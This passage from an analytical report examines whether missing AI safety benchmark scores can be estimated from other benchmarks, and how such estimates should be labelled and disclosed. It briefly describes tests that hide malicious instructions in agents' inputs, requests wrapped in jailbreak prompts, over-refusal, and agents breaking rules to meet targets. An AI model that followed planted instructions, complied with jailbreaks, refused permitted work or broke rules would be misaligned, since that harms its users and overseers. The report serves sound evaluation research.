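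An operator can usually estimate a missing capability score from another benchmark on the same concept, but this works less well for safety. The average correlation between benchmarks that share a concept was 0.29 higher for capability concepts than for safety concepts. Correlations between benchmarks on the same concept were often near zero or negative for refusal, bias and safety detection (recognizing unsafe text), so one bias score may be a poor basis for estimating another.

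The gap between capability and safety was larger among newer models. It was 0.21 among the 27 models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among the 26 released later.

Predictions of individual answers showed a similar pattern. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them twice, first giving each model one ability for both benchmarks and then a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured accuracy as the probability that a passed question received a higher prediction than a failed one. Among benchmarks that share a concept, using separate abilities raised accuracy by 0.012 for capability pairs and 0.032 for safety pairs. The gain was largest, at 0.062, when one benchmark tested refusal and the other over-refusal.

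Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks had an average correlation of −0.42, so the relationship is also negative on a different set of models and benchmarks. This is weaker than the −0.7 for OR-Bench-Hard, partly because it averages over many pairs. The correlation was −0.51 among the older models and −0.30 among the newer ones. Developers may be getting better at training models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, although each half of the sample is small. If the trend is real, a method trained on older models would exaggerate the trade-off for new ones.

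Safety benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks on other safety concepts. But the average difference was only 0.04, so it would hardly help an operator decide which scores to use.

### The effect of how answers are scored

A shared scoring format can affect how strongly two benchmarks correlate more than a shared concept does. Desai and colleagues ran a regression on the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks to predict each pair's correlation from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference, and free answers graded by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept.

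When they distinguished only between grading by a language model and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058. These coefficients are weaker evidence than they look, because every benchmark in the comparison that a language model grades is a refusal benchmark, so the distinction nearly coincides with the one between refusal and capability. The multiple-choice version of SG-Bench is more informative because it tests refusal without free answers. Its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of refusal tests with free answers.

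Bias benchmarks provide clearer evidence because several of them report separate results for race and gender. Scores for different categories on the same benchmark correlated much more strongly than scores for the same category on different benchmarks, with a difference of 0.72. A model's gender score on BBQ therefore predicts its race score on BBQ much better than it predicts its gender score on another benchmark.

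In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) kept the questions the same but changed the answer format. Models scored 4.8 points lower on BBQ and 19.6 points lower on a sycophancy test when they chose from a list of answers than when they answered freely. Free answers need a different grader, so these differences include the effect of changing the grader.

An operator can't correct every model's score by subtracting the same amount, because the scores don't move together. In a related experiment, Gringras had software split each question into parts and pass them to several copies of the model, mostly without the answer options. On the sycophancy test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower than when asked directly, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

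Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five benchmarks based on AI providers' usage policies and paired each benchmark's questions with all five scoring methods, for 25 combinations. They ran these on 13 open models, using the same stored answers for every scoring method.

The results for the questions from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, show how much the scoring method can matter:

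| Scoring method taken from | What it counts as unsafe | Share of answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | almost any answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | specific and convincing help | about 45% |
| HarmEval | anything ethically concerning | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | largely complying against policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | specific harmful details | about 12% |

Overall, changing the scoring method moved a model's score more than changing the questions did. On a scale of 0 to 1, the typical standard deviation was 0.155 across scoring methods and 0.099 across question sets. The scoring method had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

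They also compared rankings within single types of harm. For each type, the table shows the average Spearman correlation with the same type on other benchmarks and with other types on the same benchmark.

| Type of harm | Same harm, other benchmarks | Other harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
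| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

An operator missing a model's fraud score could estimate it from the model's fraud score on another benchmark or from its scores for unrelated harms on the same benchmark. For a missing privacy score, the model's scores for unrelated harms on the same benchmark would be a far better guide than its privacy score on another. Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that fraud is concrete enough for benchmark designers to agree on what a harmful answer looks like. In areas such as privacy, graders disagree about whether an answer explaining how people misuse security cameras is harmful.

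### BBQ accuracy and reasoning

In one BBQ item, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons carelessly.

Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ accuracy belongs with the bias benchmarks by comparing its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks to its average correlation with other bias benchmarks, ignoring the signs. The correlation with reasoning was 0.15 higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. Half of their BBQ score comes from questions whose text contains the answer. These questions may account for much of the correlation with reasoning, since they were the only BBQ questions on which scores rose with capability in *Safetywashing*.

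Because of this link, a missing BBQ result would be easier to estimate from reasoning tests than from other bias tests, and a known BBQ result is weak evidence about a model's score on another bias benchmark. This matters because developers often report few other bias results. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark in the release reports for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. Estimates of other bias scores based on BBQ would partly reflect reasoning performance.

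The same test can also confirm that a benchmark is labeled correctly. OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any group of capability benchmarks.

### Safety tests for AI agents

Wang and colleagues asked directly whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one safety score in place of another. They ran up to 22 models on four benchmarks. R-Judge shows a model records of what other agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo hide malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. AgentHarm tells an agent to carry out harmful tasks that take several steps. Only five models had AgentDojo results, too few for a useful comparison, but 18 had results on the other three. Here are four of them:

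| Model | R-Judge: harmless records recognized | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 (14th) | 0.81 (9th) | 0.24 (joint last) |

The small Llama model comes first on AgentHarm and last or nearly last on the other tests. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the model may have come first partly because it could not complete the tasks. The model also labeled almost every harmless record in R-Judge unsafe.

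The correlations between the three benchmarks were 0.30 for R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 for R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 for InjecAgent and AgentHarm. All three are too weak to give a useful estimate of a missing score.

R-Judge and AgentHarm scores were almost uncorrelated (0.02) across 18 models. In an early version of the study, with only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognizing harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. An operator might have used that earlier correlation to estimate missing scores, giving models that did well on one test a low score on the other.

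Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18 models. A quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what chance produces when two tests are unrelated. Even with all 18 models, the correlation is uncertain, since leaving out one developer's models moved it to anywhere between −0.22 and 0.39, depending on the developer. Correlations like the early −0.64 are probably common in public score matrices, where many pairs of benchmarks have few models in common.

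The choice of metric also changes the result. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 has a correlation of −0.29 with AgentHarm, compared with 0.02 for the share of harmless records a model recognizes. F1 is also a flawed measure of judgement, because a program that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

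An earlier study, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), compared the rankings of 12 models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. It found little agreement between the benchmarks and attributed this to differences in design. In AgentHarm the user asks for harm, in AgentDojo and InjecAgent a third party plants harmful instructions, and in ODCV-Bench the task itself creates pressure to break rules. The benchmarks also differ in what counts as a failure and who decides. This explanation is plausible, but according to the paper, its classification scheme can only identify pairs of benchmarks that are likely to disagree, not predict by how much.

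### A close match with a wide interval

Wang and colleagues did find one strong relationship. They gave the models 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three known jailbreak prompts, and compared the results with those from AgentHarm. After controlling for scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, the rank correlation was 0.72 across 19 models. The corresponding correlations for R-Judge and InjecAgent were only −0.11 and 0.21.

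AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so one would expect their scores to be closely related. OpenAI models graded both tests, which could have made the scores look more alike. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate graded by a Gemini model, the correlation was still 0.67.

The 95 percent interval for the 0.72 runs from 0.17 to 0.97. Wang and colleagues calculated it by resampling whole developers instead of single models, because the 19 models come from only eight developers and models from the same developer tend to behave alike. At the top of the interval, using one test to predict a model's place on the other would leave about a quarter of the error of a blind guess. At the bottom, it would leave 99 percent. These figures apply only to the differences between models that the knowledge tests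 do not explain.

Two further models, Command R and Qwen 2.5 7B, had jailbreak results but no valid AgentHarm run. Wang and colleagues recalculated the correlation for each of the 10,201 possible pairs of AgentHarm scores the two models could have received, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They did this instead of predicting the two missing scores from the models' other results and adding them to the sample.

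The correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78, so it is positive whatever the two models would have scored. But if both models had scored 0.90, the correlation's interval would run from −0.22 to 0.90, which includes zero.

They treated InjecAgent's invalid outputs in a similar way. Llama 3.1 8B produced a valid output in only 116 of 300 cases and resisted the attack in 32 percent of those. Its score would be 12 percent if all its invalid outputs counted as successful attacks and 74 percent if they all counted as safe. More capable models tended to produce more valid outputs (correlation 0.55), so the invalid outputs are not randomly distributed across models.

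### When one test can stand in for another

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench agree closely, yet Desai and colleagues often found weak correlations between refusal benchmarks, probably because their refusal group is more varied. It includes jailbreak attacks, a multiple-choice test and requests in German, French and Spanish. As Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran them, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both consist of harmful requests, and a language model grades the answers. One safety test is most likely to predict another when both measure nearly the same behaviour and score it in a similar way.

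The table below shows how much error some of the correlations would leave in an estimate of a missing score. Both error columns are percentages of the error from guessing the average. Some of the correlations are based on ranks, so their errors are in estimating a rank instead of a score.

| Pair of tests | Correlation | Error if the score is carried over | Error with a fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
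| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench | 0.89 | 47% | 46% |
| Fraud requests on different benchmarks | 0.84 | 56% | 54% |
| Privacy requests on different benchmarks | 0.29 | 119% | 96% |
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 0.02 | 140% | 100% |
| Refusal and over-refusal (average) | −0.42 | 169% | 91% |
| HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard | about −0.7 | 184% | 71% |

Using a model's score on one benchmark as the estimate for another is more accurate than guessing the average only if the correlation between the two benchmarks is above 0.5. The figures for a fitted line again leave out uncertainty about the line's slope and intercept.

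Even the strong correlations may overstate how well one safety benchmark predicts another on a leaderboard of leading models, because they come from very mixed groups of models, as the correlations with capability do. Khan and Hadfield-Menell included three models whose refusal training somebody had deliberately removed, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included models from one billion to about a trillion parameters. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, the safest and least safe models kept roughly the same places under every combination of questions and scoring, while one model in the middle moved nine places out of 13.

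Even where another benchmark is a good predictor, running a small part of the missing one may be better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions, each chosen according to the model's earlier answers, recovered the full rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Full SORRY-Bench results, from more than 400 questions, correlate with HarmBench at 0.89. The two kinds of correlation are not exactly comparable, but the ten answers are the model's own answers to questions from the missing benchmark.

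A benchmark can be valid even if it correlates weakly with others. Wang and colleagues expected their agent benchmarks to disagree because they test different behaviours. Desai and colleagues do not treat low correlations between safety benchmarks as evidence of poor design, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that vary independently. They compare this to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up scores for five signs, including pulse and breathing, that need not rise and fall together, so a doctor could not work out a missing breathing score from the pulse.

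## How estimated scores are disclosed and what happens when they are read as measured

A measured score of 92 and an estimated score of 92 look identical unless the publisher labels them. Every Eval Ever, the shared file format from Batzner and colleagues, has no such label. The closest rules elsewhere cover developers who use one model's test results to support conclusions about another.

### A file format with no label for estimates

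Every Eval Ever lets researchers pool results from papers, leaderboards and testing software. By May 2026, its database held more than 200,000 results. Each record gives the model, the benchmark, the score, the organisation that reported it and whether a lower score is better. Contributors can add a standard error or a confidence interval, but no field shows whether somebody ran the model on the benchmark or predicted the score.

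One field separates test runs from "documentation", meaning results copied from a paper or leaderboard. Estimated and measured scores copied from the same leaderboard would both count as documentation. An interval doesn't show that a score is estimated, because measured scores have intervals too. A contributor could write "estimated" in the free-form field for additional details, but software that processes thousands of records would miss it unless programmed to look for that wording.

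Adding a label would be fairly easy, because the project's maintainers can approve optional new fields without the longer review that major changes need. A new field must already appear in some evaluation framework or published result, and RankedAGI's labels would probably meet that condition. The existing records are a harder problem, because a blank could mean either that the score was measured or that the contributor skipped the field.

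Some of the project's software already fills gaps without labeling the filled values. Batzner and colleagues describe a converter for lm-eval-harness, a widely used testing tool. When the converter finds no numeric score for an answer, it stores a score of 0 and marks the answer as incorrect.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, 80 of its answers have a score, and 76 of those are refusals. Its refusal rate is 95 percent, but averaging the stored scores gives 76 percent because the 20 unscored answers are stored as zeros. If the benchmark counts successful attacks instead, 4 successes among the 80 scored answers is a rate of 5 percent, but the stored scores average 4 percent, which makes the model look slightly safer. The benchmark totals in the database come from the testing tool's own summary, so the zeros affect only people who recalculate scores from individual answers.

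### What the reporting standards cover

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voluntary standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities that could help someone build a weapon. A reviewer scores a report on 28 criteria, giving 1 point, half a point or none for each. Several criteria would also help a reader judge an estimated score, such as those on the number of questions, the exact model version and the uncertainty of the result. But all the criteria are written for results from testing some version of the model, and none covers a score predicted from other benchmarks.

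Under the standard, a developer gets no credit for information that is available elsewhere but missing from the report. This rule would suit estimated scores well, because a leaderboard that followed it would put the label next to the estimate instead of on a separate page about methods.

Government guidance is also voluntary. In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, released draft guidelines on automated benchmark tests (AI 800-2). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, they cover how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyse and report the results. In AI 800-3, NIST presents a statistical method that often measures the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely, and illustrates it with 22 models and three capability benchmarks. More precise intervals would make measured scores easier to compare with estimates, but the method requires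 test results.

NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network for AI measurement, doesn't cover the interpretation of results or adversarial tests of safeguards, including automated refusal tests. The second exclusion leaves out some of the scores that matter most on a safety leaderboard. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government, proposes more general principles for everyone who evaluates AI, meant to make results easier to interpret and compare.

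*Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues, presents software that adds warnings for readers to records from Every Eval Ever. The warnings cover missing test settings, incomplete documentation, who reported a score and whether scores are comparable, but not whether a score was estimated.

Their audit also suggests that a voluntary label would often be left blank. In 96.5 percent of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where both developers and outsiders reported results, outsiders filled in 16.6 percent of these fields and developers filled in none.

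### Results borrowed from another version

Developers sometimes test an early version of a model and then change it before release. McCaslin and colleagues require a report to state whether the tested version is identical to the released one. If the developer tested only earlier or alternative versions, the report must also include an estimate of how those versions' capabilities differ from the released model's to receive full credit.

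Suppose an early version of a model scored 60 on a biology test, and nobody repeated the test on the released version. On a related test, the early version scored 50 and the released version scored 56. A report that lists 60 under the released model's name presents the early version's score as if it had been measured on the released model. A reader would learn much more from "60 (early version; the released version scored 6 points higher on a related test)".

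The standard allows several ways to estimate the difference. A developer can run both versions on a benchmark where neither scores near the maximum, as in this example, or explain how their training differed and what effect that probably had. A brief description is also acceptable, so "slightly more capable" could earn full credit, although readers couldn't use it to adjust the score.

Readers also can't infer much about a model's behaviour from a statement about its capability, because safety training can change behaviour separately. Scores with and without safety measures can even differ in a surprising direction. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safety measures than without them.

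### When the EU lets one model vouch for another

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains more detailed conditions for this kind of inference. It is part of a voluntary code that AI companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular risk, such as help with biological weapons. The reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared, or have passed a full risk assessment that the company reported to the EU's AI Office. The company must also know the reference model in detail and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

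The company must then compare the two models. It must foresee no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm, and know of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. It must also run short benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, and the new model must not score higher on any of them, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.

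These invented scores show how the benchmark condition works:

| Model | General capability | Biology test | Meets the benchmark condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70 | 40 | – |
| New model 1 | 68 | 40 | yes |
| New model 2 | 68 | 46 | only if the increase is minor and does not materially raise the risk |
| New model 3 | 68 | 38 (estimated) | no, because nobody ran the test |

New model 3 has the lowest biology score but fails, because the code requires the company to have run the benchmarks. The company can apply a conclusion about one model's risk to another, but it can't use predicted scores to justify doing so.

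A company that meets all the conditions still has to run its own evaluations of the new model. It doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk, or give outsiders free access to study the risk after release. If the model counts as similarly safe for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the report updates it would otherwise have to send the AI Office every six months.

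The company must explain to the AI Office how the model meets the criteria. The public may never see this explanation, because companies don't have to publish a summary of their report on a similarly safe or safer model. An outsider might not be able to tell whether a safety claim depends only on the new model's own tests or partly on the reference model's.

The benchmark condition covers capabilities. For behaviour and safeguards, the company only has to be unaware of any worrying difference. This works better for dangerous knowledge, which closely follows general capability, than for refusals or resistance to attack. A company may be unaware of a difference because it has barely compared the two models' behaviour. However, its own evaluations would probably reveal a large difference, and the code requires a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

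If every new model became the reference for the next one, ten one-point increases would make the last model ten points more capable than the first. The code seems to limit this by requiring a newer reference model to have completed the full risk assessment, and it treats the exemptions as skipped parts of that assessment. But it doesn't explicitly mention such chains. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped.

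### How an estimate can pass for a measurement

The label that marks a score as estimated is most easily lost when someone copies the score. RankedAGI shows estimates in faint or italic type, which disappears when someone types the numbers into a spreadsheet. Raschka's gallery already shows Artificial Analysis's estimates without the page that explains them.

The same could happen in a database, though no case is known. Batzner and colleagues list a converter that imports Artificial Analysis's composite scores, and the database attributes 8,104 evaluation runs to that company. If the company's data feed contained an estimated score, the format would have no field to mark it, and researchers could easily use it as a test result.

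An estimate can also remain in spreadsheets and articles that copied it after the operator runs the test and replaces the original with the result. In Every Eval Ever, contributors correct an error by adding a new record and linking it to the old one, but this doesn't correct copies outside the database.

Averaging hides estimates in a different way, because a composite score doesn't show which of its parts were measured. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a July 2026 list of comments on Every Eval Ever, describes a similar loss of information. One reviewer complained that averages over a whole group of benchmarks look the same as results on a single benchmark, so "my pipeline has to guess this with heuristics". Another gave the example of a multilingual test whose average over all languages appears as the same kind of score as the result for one language. Other researchers would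 therefore receive a composite containing estimates with no sign that it was an average or that parts of it were estimated.

Suppose a composite averages five safety tests, and two of a model's scores are estimates with a typical error (standard deviation) of 8 points. If the two errors are unrelated, the composite's typical error is 8 × √2 / 5 = 2.3 points. If they always go in the same direction, which is plausible when both come from the same method, it is 8 × 2 / 5 = 3.2 points. If the model appears to lead a fully tested one by two points, it has a 19 to 27 percent chance of actually being behind, assuming normally distributed errors and exact measured scores.

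Estimates can also become inputs to other estimates. Suppose tests A and B correlate at 0.7, tests B and C correlate at 0.7, and A is related to C only through B. A model has a score on A alone. An operator estimates B from A, then uses that estimate to predict C. If scores on C have a standard deviation of 10 points, an analyst who takes B for a measured score would expect a typical error of

√(1 − 0.7²) × 10 = 7.1 points.

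But A and C correlate at only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the typical error is really

√(1 − 0.49²) × 10 = 8.7 points.

The prediction of C may be the best available, but the stated uncertainty is too small. Unlabelled estimates would also spoil hold-out tests, because a researcher could hide an estimate, predict it almost perfectly with a similar method, and learn only that the two methods agree.

### A model that needs 90 to pass

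Suppose a company approves a model only if it scores at least 90 on a safety test. Nobody has run the test, but a leaderboard estimates the score at 92. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the model's true score is below the pass mark is

P(true score < 90) = Φ((90 − 92) / s),

where s is the standard deviation of the errors and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The last column of the table assumes that estimates are on average three points too high, as they might be if developers withhold bad results.

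| Standard deviation | Chance of failing if estimates are right on average | Chance of failing if they are 3 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 16% | 69% |
| 4 points | 31% | 60% |
| 8 points | 40% | 55% |

The estimate is 92 in every row, so a reader who sees only that number can't tell a fairly likely outcome from one with close to even odds. A standard deviation of 8 is not extreme, since BenchPress's 90 percent intervals, which are about 27 points wide on mostly capability benchmarks, correspond to a standard deviation of about 8 if the errors are normal.

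Whether a 16 percent chance of failure is acceptable depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. Suppose approving a model that would fail does ten times as much damage as rejecting one that would pass. If p is the chance of failure, approval is the better choice only if 10p is less than 1 − p, so p must be below 1/11, or about 9 percent. The estimate must therefore be at least 1.34 standard deviations above the pass mark, which is 92.7 if the standard deviation is 2 points and 100.7 if it is 8. An estimate of 100.7 is impossible on a scale that ends at 100, so in that case the company would have to run the test or reject the model.

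The risk grows when a model has to pass several tests. If it needs at least 90 on each of five tests and its estimated score on each is 92, with a standard error of 2, the chance that it fails at least one is 58 percent if the errors are independent. The chance is lower if the errors tend to go in the same direction.

Choosing the model with the highest estimate also tends to select one whose score was overestimated. Suppose ten models would all score 86 if tested, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 4. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 92 on average. A buyer who picks that model will think it passes comfortably, although all ten would fail.

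Measured scores are uncertain too. If a model refuses 92 of 100 randomly chosen harmful requests, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, which implies a 23 percent chance that the model's refusal rate on all such requests is below 90 percent. A score from a 100-question test can therefore be less certain than an unusually accurate estimate. But the tester can reduce sampling error by asking more questions. If the model refuses 920 of 1,000 requests, the chance falls to about 1 percent. Adding questions to other benchmarks would not reduce an estimate's error in the same way, because some of that error comes from real differences between the benchmarks.

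### The minimum a publisher should disclose

Each of these failures suggests something a publisher should disclose. The example entries are for a model with an estimated score of 92 and a standard deviation of 8.

| What to disclose | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Label on each score | estimated | A copied estimate looks like a test result |
| Method and date | regression, December 2026 | Nobody can check the estimate or tell whether it is out of date |
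| Inputs | measured scores on two other refusal tests | Readers can't see that an estimate relies on capability scores or on other estimates |
| Interval | 79 to 100, with 90 percent probability | A reader treats 92 as a clear pass |
| Coverage | three of five scores measured | A composite seems to rest on five tests |
| Ranking without estimates | 2nd with estimates, unranked without | Readers can't see how much the model's place depends on predictions |

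The label has to be in the downloadable data as well as on the web page, because a colour or footnote would be lost when someone copies the scores. In a format like Every Eval Ever, the label needs to be a required field with fixed values such as "measured" and "estimated".

The interval should come from hold-out tests on similar safety benchmarks, if the publisher has enough data to run them. Because these tests cover only published scores, the publisher should also say that the true score could be lower if developers have withheld bad results.

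Coverage, when calculated as the share of tests that were measured, can mislead if the tests have unequal weights. If a composite combines a measured test with a weight of 0.25 and an estimated test with a weight of 1, half of its scores are measured, but the measured score carries only 20 percent of the total weight. A publisher that weights tests unequally should report the measured share of the total weight.

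The operator can produce the ranking without estimates by including only fully tested models, comparing all models on the tests they have in common, or publishing lower and upper bounds like those of the AI Pluralism Index. It should not delete the estimates and average the remaining scores.

All of this requires little extra work, because an operator that has calculated an estimate already knows the method, the inputs and which cells were empty. The interval takes the most effort, but an operator that can't produce one has no good basis for publishing the estimate.

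### Whether to publish estimates at all

The best argument for publishing estimates is that the alternatives can be unfair too. Ranking only fully tested models leaves out most new ones, and averaging whatever scores are available rewards models with missing scores. Well-labelled estimates can reduce both problems if they predict the missing scores reasonably well.

Estimates can also help testers decide what to run next. Suppose one model has an estimated score of 92 and another 70, both with a standard deviation of 8 and a pass mark of 90. The chance of failing is 40 percent for the first and more than 99 percent for the second. A company with money for one test should usually spend it on the first model, because the result could easily change its decision.

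An estimate can also expose a faulty measurement. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reported score of zero on BBQ is implausible, and an estimate based on the earlier Gemini model would have shown that the result needed checking.

The main argument for leaving missing scores blank is that an empty cell is hard to misread. A reader in a hurry will compare estimated scores and ignore their uncertainty intervals, and a journalist or buyer may never open the page that explains the method. A favourable estimate also gives the developer less reason to pay for a test. The models with the least predictable behaviour most need testing, and their estimates are likely to be the least accurate.

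Estimates are easiest to justify for readers who run tests, and gaps for readers who are choosing a model. An operator can serve both groups by leaving missing scores blank in its main safety ranking and publishing the estimates in a separate table of tests worth running. When someone runs one of those tests, the operator can publish the result next to the old estimate. After a few dozen such pairs, it could calculate how accurate its estimates are for safety scores that nobody had selected for publication.
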